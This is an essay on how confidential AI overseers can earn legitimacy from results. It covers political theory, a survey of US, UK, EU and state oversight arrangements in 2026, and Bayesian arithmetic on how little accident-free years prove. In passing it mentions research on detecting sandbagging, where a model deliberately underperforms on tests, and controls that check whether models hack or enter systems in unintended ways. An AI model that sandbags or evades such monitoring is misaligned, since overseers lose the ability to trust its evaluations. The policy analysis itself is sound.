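# Output legitimacy for AI overseers whose successes the public cannot see

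## What does it mean for an overseer to be legitimate because of its results?

Output legitimacy is the standing a governing body gains from results that serve the people it affects. Political scientists developed the idea mainly for unelected institutions, such as central banks, regulatory agencies and the institutions of the European Union (EU). The idea is now relevant to AI overseers, the public or private bodies that test, audit or supervise the developers of the most advanced AI systems on behalf of people outside those companies. Some of these overseers are confidential, meaning they largely withhold their methods, findings or decisions from the public.

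Suppose that a government sets up an institute to test new AI models before their release. Its staff spend several weeks trying to make one model help design a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. They report to the developer and to a minister, but publish neither the tests nor the findings. The developer releases the model, and a year later nothing terrible has happened. The director then asks parliament for a larger budget and the power to block releases, mainly on the grounds that the year passed without a disaster. The testers may have found a serious danger that the developer then removed, found nothing because the model was harmless, or missed a danger that nobody has yet exploited. A member of parliament without access to the files cannot tell from the uneventful year which of these happened.

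### Having the right to authority and seeming to have it

The director wants two kinds of legitimacy that are often confused. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, whether or not anyone believes it does. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. Ruling here means issuing rules and using rewards or penalties to secure compliance. When people argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule, which an opinion poll would not settle.

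The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to Max Weber. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts, Weber treated legitimacy as a belief among participants, which could rest on tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. The political theorist David Beetham objected that people's belief in the legitimacy of power is not enough to make it legitimate; the power must be justifiable in terms of their beliefs. This difference matters when power is exercised in secret. People may trust a testing institute because its director is impressive, yet also believe that nobody should exercise public power without inspection. Their trust would then be unjustified by their own standards.

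According to Buchanan and Keohane, people who recognise an institution as legitimate have "content-independent" reasons to comply with its rules, or at least not to interfere with them. These reasons do not depend on whether people think the rules are good. A club member, for example, has such a reason to follow the club's rules because they agreed to them. A confidential overseer needs this sort of acceptance more than most bodies do, since the public cannot examine the content of its verdicts.

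The more a body asks people to sacrifice, the more legitimacy it needs. In *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2013) notes that governments can coerce people or pay them, but a government that relied mainly on either would be oppressive and wasteful. It therefore needs most people to comply voluntarily, even when a decision hurts them. An institute that only advises developers can manage with fairly little legitimacy. Once it can block a release, it imposes large costs on a company, and once the public relies on its clearance, people live with a risk they have not inspected. The new powers the director is requesting would therefore require more legitimacy than the institute needed before.

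### Government by the people and for the people

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) explains the sources of democratic legitimacy using the phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people" from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy corresponds to "by the people", meaning that binding decisions should originate in the community's authentic preferences, and people comply because the laws are in some sense their own. Output legitimacy corresponds to "for the people", meaning that decisions should serve the common interest, and people have reason to obey because government can deal with problems they cannot solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. Scharpf had first drawn the distinction in 1970. The vocabulary comes from David Easton's systems theory, which in 1965 described citizens' demands and support as the input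 of a political system and government decisions and actions as its output.

Output legitimacy requires more than effectiveness. Scharpf gives it a positive part, the capacity to solve common problems, and a negative part, what governments must not do if they are to count as governing for the people. Checks and balances and individual rights belong to the negative part because they stop office holders from using their powers to benefit themselves or their clients. By the same standard, an AI overseer could help prevent a disaster and still lack output legitimacy, for instance if it used its privileged access to favour one developer over another.

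The distinction became prominent in the debate over the EU. Scharpf (1999), in *Governing in Europe*, argued that legal and economic integration was weakening national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy, and that new European capacities did not fully make up the loss. Yet for decades hardly anyone had complained of a "democratic deficit". Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, suggests that this was because people did not think European policies violated interests that mattered much to them politically. Giandomenico Majone had gone further and described the EU as a "regulatory state", whose rules promote efficiency. On his view, efficient rules raise general welfare without hurting significant interests, so they need no electoral mandate, and political intervention would only damage the results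 on which their legitimacy depends.

Scharpf thought this was easy to refute. Liberalising state monopolies may have helped consumers, but it also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs, and any regulation of competition helps some competitors and hurts others. The same objection applies to an AI overseer. Delaying one company's model helps its rivals, and clearing a model exposes people to risk even if they get nothing from it. Although the overseer's work is technical, it still leaves some people worse off, and they can ask what gives it the right to do that.

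Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that input and output legitimacy leave out the "black box" of governance between the two. She called the missing element throughput legitimacy, which depends on how efficiently procedures run, whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens have access to information, and whether organised groups outside government get a hearing. She added governing *with* the people to Lincoln's government of, by and for the people.

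Throughput, the quality of procedure, works differently from participation and results. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report that much of the literature assumes good results can offset weak participation and the reverse, although Scharpf himself denied that either could fully replace the other. They argue that good procedure cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, but bad procedure can discredit both results and participation. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, cites the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 after charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlarging the Union. Schmidt also argues that procedure is especially important where voters are far from the decision and its results stay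 uncertain for some time, which closely describes AI testing.

### Why unelected expert bodies lean on results

Central banks and safety regulators have little input legitimacy by design. A government facing an election may want low interest rates while prices are rising, and a minister may want a factory open before its inspectors have finished. Legislators give such decisions to an independent body to protect them from short-term pressure. The body then cannot cite its responsiveness as a reason to obey it, because being responsive would defeat the purpose. Scharpf connects the two kinds of legitimacy with the older contrast between governors as agents and governors as trustees. An agent carries out instructions, while a trustee uses independent judgement for someone else's benefit, so it is natural to judge a trustee by how the beneficiaries have fared.

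Independent central banks and regulators still draw some legitimacy from democratic input. In national democracies, according to Scharpf, their independence generally rests on legislation that also specifies their purposes and the means they may use. If their policies stay in conflict with what political majorities strongly want, an ordinary law can reverse their choices or end their independence. An AI overseer that works under a voluntary agreement with developers may have no such law behind it, so its legitimacy would depend more on its results.

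### Four conditions for judging a claim from results

Results can support a claim to authority only if somebody is able to judge them. Buchanan and Keohane's analysis of accountability supplies most of what this requires. Accountability, they write, has three elements: standards for the body to meet, information with which others can apply those standards, and the ability of those others to impose sanctions. Their separate test of "comparative benefit" adds something. People have reason to support an institution because it provides benefits that they could not otherwise obtain, and nobody can establish this without some idea of what would have happened in its absence. Put together, and applied to a public that has to judge a body by its results, these elements give four conditions:

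1. The people affected agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a good result.
2. They can observe whether that result has come about.
3. They can attribute it to the body, and not to luck or to the work of others.
4. They can reward the body for good results or sanction it for bad ones, directly or through representatives.

Each condition prevents a different problem. If people disagree about the goal, some will see failure where others see success. If the public cannot observe the results, the body judges its own performance. Even when both conditions are met, the body may still get credit for good results it did not cause if nobody can tell what caused them. And if nobody can reward or sanction the body, the public's opinion of it, however accurate, has no effect on who holds power.

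Observation also requires more than access to information. Buchanan and Keohane point out that information serves accountability only if outsiders can get it without unreasonable expense or effort, someone has integrated and interpreted it, it reaches the people entitled to judge, and those people have a motive to use it. Ten thousand pages of raw test logs would not meet most of these conditions.

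### An ordinary case: a central bank with an inflation target

When a legislature makes stable prices a central bank's purpose, for example, a published target of 2 per cent inflation lets anyone check whether the bank is achieving it. A statistical office outside the bank publishes the inflation rate every month, so the public can see a miss without access to the bank's files.

Working out how much of the result is due to the central bank takes more effort. An oil shock can push prices up whatever the bank does, and a worldwide fall in inflation can make a careless bank look competent. But the bank announces its interest rates on known dates, and economists can compare what followed with the experience of other countries that met the same shock. After many years and several shocks, a good record is unlikely to be luck. If the record is bad, the legislature can replace the leadership when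 terms expire, rewrite the mandate or withdraw the bank's independence.

Real central banks meet the conditions only partly. An EU treaty requires the European Central Bank to "maintain price stability", and Scharpf judges the bank more insulated from politically accountable actors than any national central bank, including the German Bundesbank. Changing the treaty requires the agreement of every member government and ratification by every national parliament, so Europeans can observe the bank's results well but can sanction it only with great difficulty. Agreement on the goal may also be limited to one country. Before the common currency, as Scharpf noted, the Bundesbank's interest rates could be legitimate in Germany and still affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. A national AI overseer is in a similar position when it clears a model used worldwide.

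### What a confidential AI overseer lacks

Almost everyone shares a confidential AI overseer's basic goal of avoiding a catastrophe. People agree less about how much delay, expense or lost benefit a given reduction in risk is worth, and the overseer has no published target comparable to a central bank's 2 per cent inflation target. A legislature could partly address this by writing a clearer mandate, which would not require revealing any secrets.

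The institute's director claims that a catastrophe would have happened, or would have been more likely, without the institute, but the public can see only that no catastrophe has happened. Inflation can be measured every month and drifts visibly when policy is poor, whereas years may pass without a catastrophe whether the overseer is good or bad.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the overseer caused a good result, and secrecy makes this harder. A year without incidents could be due to the developer's own safeguards, another regulator, a shortage of capable attackers or chance. Outsiders can at least see when a central bank changes interest rates and then look for the effect. With a confidential overseer, they don't know whether or when it told a developer to change a model.

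An overseer may be formally subject to sanction. Parliament can cut a public institute's budget or rewrite its mandate, but the developer that pays a private auditor's fees may have more power over that auditor than parliament does. In either case, those who have the power to sanction have no evidence to guide their use of it until something goes visibly wrong.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need in order to evaluate it, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller will not let a mechanic look at it. They wrote with bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, and the inference is weaker when an honest institution would also have to withhold the information. Competent and incompetent AI overseers both have a good reason not to publish a working method for extracting weapons advice from a model, so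 the public cannot tell them apart by their silence on that point. That reason does not cover who funds an overseer or whether it has any procedure for handling a dangerous finding, and an overseer that also withholds these facts is much closer to the seller who refuses the inspection.

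## Which AI overseers work in confidence, and what does the public see of their results?

As of December 2026, most real counterparts of the testing institute imagined above work at least partly in confidence. The United States government reviews some new AI models before release under unpublished rules. The United Kingdom's testing institute chooses which of its results to make public. The EU and California require developers to file reports that officials can read more fully than the public can. The law limits what officials and developers may withhold in the EU and California, while officials in Washington and London can change what is withheld by giving an instruction.

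### The American review before release

President Donald Trump created the American review on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold.

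In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets access. The developer can also help the government choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences, particularly in critical infrastructure.

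The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, so in principle a developer could decline all this and release its model anyway. Events in the summer of 2026 made refusal look riskier. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks the companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. That is a guess about their motives, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its main products has an obvious reason to cooperate.

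Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Trump's order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

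Some of the contents leaked within days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would share the work, so outsiders would not know which office to credit or blame for a review.

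The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in July, before the framework existed. It identified three ways the review could miss a danger: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Five months later, the public still cannot check any of the three because it does not know which companies participate, what the criteria are or how long any review has lasted.

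### What the records request produced

In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, to ask for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, without any oversight from Congress or the public. The order's text disclaims such a power, but nobody outside the process can show how officials use the framework in practice.

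The government's first response came within two weeks and was 132 pages long, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the response showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration refused in a letter of 30 October. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the letter and its attached index. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. It cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential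 business information, and the privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

The index, which had to describe each record, is now the best official evidence about the review. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026. Another 28 records, dated between 25 June and 17 September, are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. Officials therefore began approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The index does not show what the reviewers found in any model or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

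The government pointed to a draft executive order from May as the legal authority behind the review. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government withheld it as privileged. The published order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. Outsiders therefore know that the president claims the power to run the review but can't see his lawyers' reasoning.

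The government's reasons for keeping the framework secret also seem to have changed. In August a White House official defended not publishing the framework, which the order had left unclassified. In October the government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". A court could test that claim, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it by early November. The framework is not known to have been released since then.

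### The testing centre that stopped reporting

Until June 2026, Americans could learn something about official testing from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that the Biden administration had founded as the AI Safety Institute. The week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to unnamed people. CAISI kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working together, but gave the Journal no reason for the halt.

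The centre had published its results by custom. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. A White House instruction was therefore enough to end the practice, and no developer or member of the public had a right to object.

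The halt has not been complete. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. But even on Chinese models, the centre seems to disclose less than before. In August Representative Ro Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). An assessment of a Chinese model may help people decide whether to adopt it, but it does not show them how well the government reviews the American models that most of them already use.

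The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department says the change recognises the technology's advance. The centre's stated job still includes unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its remit is wider than the cyber benchmarks in Trump's order.

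In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) attributes this to two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article also describes a weak institution, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISSI lost one director within days in April and his successor a few months later, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director.

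Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right. While the centre published its assessments, outside researchers could at least compare them with their own tests of the same models and notice if its conclusions became oddly mild. Without the assessments, they would have little chance of detecting political interference, and an honest centre could not easily show that there had been none.

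### The White House accord

After AI companies disclosed a series of hacking incidents involving their own models, Trump asked the industry to police itself. On 29 September, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

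The accord is only 308 words long. Baker Botts, a law firm, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), divides its commitments into four layers:

1. Internal controls track how models behave during training and deployment, including whether they hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor independently assesses the controls.
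4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and enforces any repairs.

CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

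Outsiders will be able to check some of these milestones, such as whether a company has announced a process. But the audit reports go to the company's board, and none of the milestones commits the company to publishing them. The public might learn in January that every signatory has an auditor without learning what any auditor found. The companies also hire the auditors, which raises the question of how independent the auditors can be.

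It is also unclear what the government will see. According to ABC News, the administration had not said as of November how it would monitor the accord. It does have a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has a working group on the accord and plans a system through which labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Such a system could make officials much better informed without telling the public anything.

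Supporters of the accord say it leaves companies room to innovate, including in safety. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". In AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, he also points out that companies now release new generations of models within weeks of each other. At that pace, a signatory could release one or more models between signing the accord and its board committee's first meeting.

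### Britain, the EU and two American states

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, but it has kept publishing. Its website offers a Frontier AI Trends Report, a May 2026 report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and a paper testing ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart also published joint reports on the results of their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

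In a 2024 account of its approach, the institute said it would publish selected parts of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential, because developers might otherwise game the tests. Other researchers can therefore examine some of its work, which is an advantage over the American review. However, the institute chooses what to publish. If it published five results and withheld fifty, a reader would need to know about the fifty before drawing conclusions from the five. No statute requires it to publish, so a minister could stop it from publishing, much as the White House stopped CAISI.

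EU law entitles officials to more information. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Developers can sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a framework for managing these risks and a report on each model that explains what risks they found and why they consider them acceptable.

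The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. The Act also requires officials to protect confidential material. The code puts duties on developers and does not commit the AI Office to publishing its opinion of a report. Europeans would not learn from the developer's summary whether the AI Office ever sent back a weak report.

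California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, specifies in more detail what must be public and what may stay confidential. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

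SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts these reports and summaries from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents. This yearly report will show how many incidents developers disclosed, but it can't show how many they prevented or failed to notice.

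Illinois' SB 315 adds audits of developers. An auditor can check a company's claims against internal records, which someone who reads only the published framework cannot do. How much the public gains from that depends on how much of the auditor's findings it sees.

| Body | What it judges | What is published | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release review under Order 14409 | Whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and which partners get it early | The executive order and an index of withheld records | Reviewing agencies and participating developers |
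| CAISSI | Capabilities and security risks of American and foreign models | Some research and at least one assessment of a Chinese model since June 2026 | Government officials |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House accord | Whether a company's internal controls work | The accord and its timetable | The company and its board |
| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities and safeguards of frontier models | Research, trend reports and selected test results | The institute, the government and the developer concerned |
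| EU AI Office | Whether developers of the most capable models meet their legal duties | Developers' summaries, where necessary | The AI Office, under duties of confidentiality |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Anonymised yearly figures from 2027; developers publish their own frameworks and model reports | The office, which may pass reports to other parts of government |

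### Reasons for secrecy and demands for disclosure

The American government's reasons for secrecy are most convincing for the benchmarks, which could help attackers and which developers could train a model to pass or fail. The government also has a plausible reason to withhold the names of trusted partners, which it says it derived from companies' confidential customer lists. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models are themselves a target. None of these reasons explains why the government withholds the number of models it has reviewed.

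A Semafor column on the framework offers a different defence. The writer concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars that way. But he argues that the science is too young for the government to be hiding a reliable safety test. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. He says this knowledge has strategic value for cyber offence and defence, and that any government would keep it private.

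If that is right, the proper measure of the American review is how much sooner hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies could prepare for a new model's capabilities, rather than whether a year passes without a catastrophe. An overseer could do well by this measure and still let dangerous models reach the public, or do badly in a year when nothing went wrong. The secrecy would then leave the public unsure which results the government is trying to achieve, as well as unable to judge them.

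Some critics object to secret rules as such. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that when only a few powerful people know the terms and criteria, the result is "fertile ground for corruption" and avoidable mistakes. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework, told Nolan (2026) that she wants a civilian agency to do the work, where outsiders can see and question it.

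Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that firms the White House did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Secrecy would then reduce the number of models that a voluntary overseer can examine. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), a group of senators argued that opaque, case-by-case restrictions could make Chinese systems look more predictable than American ones, and called for a clear public framework.

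Publishing the rules would meet most of these objections, but to judge whether the review works, the public would also need to know what the reviewers found. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged officials to let CAISI resume publishing its findings and evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

De Mooy, whose proposal covers both rules and results, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She draws on export control, where the government has for decades published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while classifying its methods of assessment. She would have the government explain in unclassified terms what determines whether a model is covered, how long a review can last, how it chooses trusted partners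 and how a developer can appeal. If the time limit expired, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

She asks that the public get, at a minimum, annual unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would receive unclassified summaries, and the government would promptly announce any review that ended in a restriction and give its reasons. Reviewers who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could send the arrangement back to Congress for renewal. These consequences matter because CAISI's assessments stopped without triggering any.

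The statistics would be easy to produce, but they would be less anonymous than statistics usually are. So few companies build frontier models that if a yearly table showed four reviews and one long delay, competitors could probably guess which model had been held up. De Mooy would accept that, since she thinks classification should protect specific technical findings and not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The table still would not show whether the delay had removed a danger.

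## How much does a year without a catastrophe show about the overseer?

A year without a catastrophe is usually weak evidence that an overseer works. If an overseer halves a yearly risk of 2 per cent, even ten years without a catastrophe should barely change anyone's opinion of it. The member of parliament who cannot see the institute's files can work this out with Bayes' rule, a theorem for calculating how much evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim.

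### Weighing a clean record

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 50 per cent holds odds of 1 to 1 on it, and 80 per cent corresponds to 4 to 1. To take account of new evidence, they multiply their odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

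Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains that evidence shifts probability towards hypotheses in proportion to how likely they made that evidence. If two hypotheses make the evidence almost equally likely, it hardly helps anyone choose between them.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year with an effective overseer and a 2 per cent chance with an idle one, which prevents nothing. Assume also that these chances stay the same, that each year's outcome is independent of the others, and that people would notice a catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 0.99 with the effective overseer and 0.98 with the idle one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A member of parliament who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the overseer was effective should raise that to about 50.25 per cent after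 the director's uneventful year.

Over ten clean years the ratio is (0.99/0.98)¹⁰, about 1.11, and the belief rises from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. The change is small because even an idle overseer has an 82 per cent chance of ten clean years, compared with 90 per cent for the effective one. Raising the belief from 50 to 91 per cent requires a ratio of 10, which takes about 227 clean years.

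A catastrophe is much stronger evidence about the overseer than a clean year. It is half as probable with an effective overseer as with an idle one, a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so a 50 per cent belief that the overseer is effective falls to 33 per cent. It would take about 68 clean years to bring that belief back to 50 per cent. The imbalance between credit and blame is therefore partly reasonable, even if human psychology adds to it. But a single catastrophe would not prove that the overseer was idle, since even an effective one has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade.

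The starting belief of 50 per cent is arbitrary, and ten years without a catastrophe do little to correct a mistaken one. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent should end at about 11 per cent, and a supporter who started at 90 per cent should end at about 91 per cent.

### When a clean record counts for more

The two yearly risks above are invented, and other figures give different results. The table starts from a 50 per cent belief in each case.

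| Yearly risk with an effective overseer | Yearly risk with an idle one | Likelihood ratio after ten clean years | Belief after ten clean years | Clean years needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.11 | 52.5% | 227 |
| 0% | 2% | 1.22 | 55.0% | 114 |
| 9% | 10% | 1.12 | 52.8% | 208 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.01 | 50.2% | 2,557 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.84 | 74.0% | 22 |

When both risks are small, the likelihood ratio after n years without a catastrophe is roughly e^(n × d), where e is about 2.718 and d is the difference between the yearly risks with and without the overseer. This difference matters much more than the share of the risk that the overseer removes. If an overseer cuts the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, it removes nine tenths of the danger, but a decade without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that it works. Even if a perfect overseer removed a yearly risk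 of 2 per cent, a clean decade would raise belief that it works from 50 to only 55 per cent.

People therefore learn quickly from a clean record only when the danger is large and the overseer is strong. To argue that the institute is in this position, shown in the table's last row, the director would need separate evidence that the danger was large, because a clean record is, if anything, evidence that it was small. A catastrophe would also damage trust more in this position. It would be 100 times as probable with an idle overseer as with a strong one, so it would cut a 50 per cent belief that the overseer is strong to about 1 per cent.

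Comparing countries, as economists do with central banks, is another way to learn faster. If ten countries each had an overseer and their risks were independent, ten calendar years without a catastrophe would supply 100 clean years. That record would be about 2.8 times as likely if the annual risk were 1 per cent as if it were 2 per cent. But it would be evidence about such overseers in general, and one of them could still be bad. The risks would also be far from independent, since companies sell the same models worldwide and a single failure could harm all ten countries.

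### How large the risk could still be

The public may care less about the overseer's merits than about how much danger remains. To measure that danger, statisticians usually look for the highest yearly risk that is still plausible given the record. If the risk were 26 per cent a year, ten years in a row without a catastrophe would happen only 5 per cent of the time. They call 26 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound after ten such years, and they cannot rule out lower risks at that level of confidence.

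After n clean years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk is the r that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For long records this is close to 3/n, though for ten years that shortcut gives 30 per cent instead of 26. After one clean year the bound is 95 per cent, so the director's year excludes almost nothing. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent a year would take 299 clean years. People may have good reasons to think the risk is much lower than these bounds, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the record.

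Engineers met this problem decades ago with software that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They imagine an observer with no prior knowledge who watches a program run without failure for a time t₀. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, the observer should give the program this chance of surviving for a further time t:

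t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure (more than 110,000 years for a single copy) to have even odds of another billion. Likewise, after ten years without a catastrophe, someone who knew nothing else about AI would have even odds of ten more.

An observer who is more confident than the record alone justifies must be relying on prior beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach those odds, the observer must essentially believe before the test begins that the program will run that long. An AI overseer's supporters are in much the same position if they claim after only a few years that the risk is tiny. They may be right, but their confidence comes almost entirely from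 what they believed at the start.

A method's past success adds less assurance than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all of n independent uses, and the observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the institute had cleared ten models and all had proved safe. The chance that the next clearance was also correct would be 11/12, leaving about an 8 per cent chance of a mistake. Unlike the engineers, the public would also have to take the ten successes on trust, since a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused looks the same as a safe one.

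In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini maintain that their basic message still holds, but reject the common reading that they had set one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. For example, cheaper computers allow much longer simulated tests, although people then have to check whether the test equipment is trustworthy. Where the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini would rather have society openly decide how much risk to accept than have experts claim more than the evidence can prove. For an AI overseer, that would mean telling parliament how much risk the evidence cannot rule out and letting it decide whether to accept that risk.

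### Starting beliefs and correlated years

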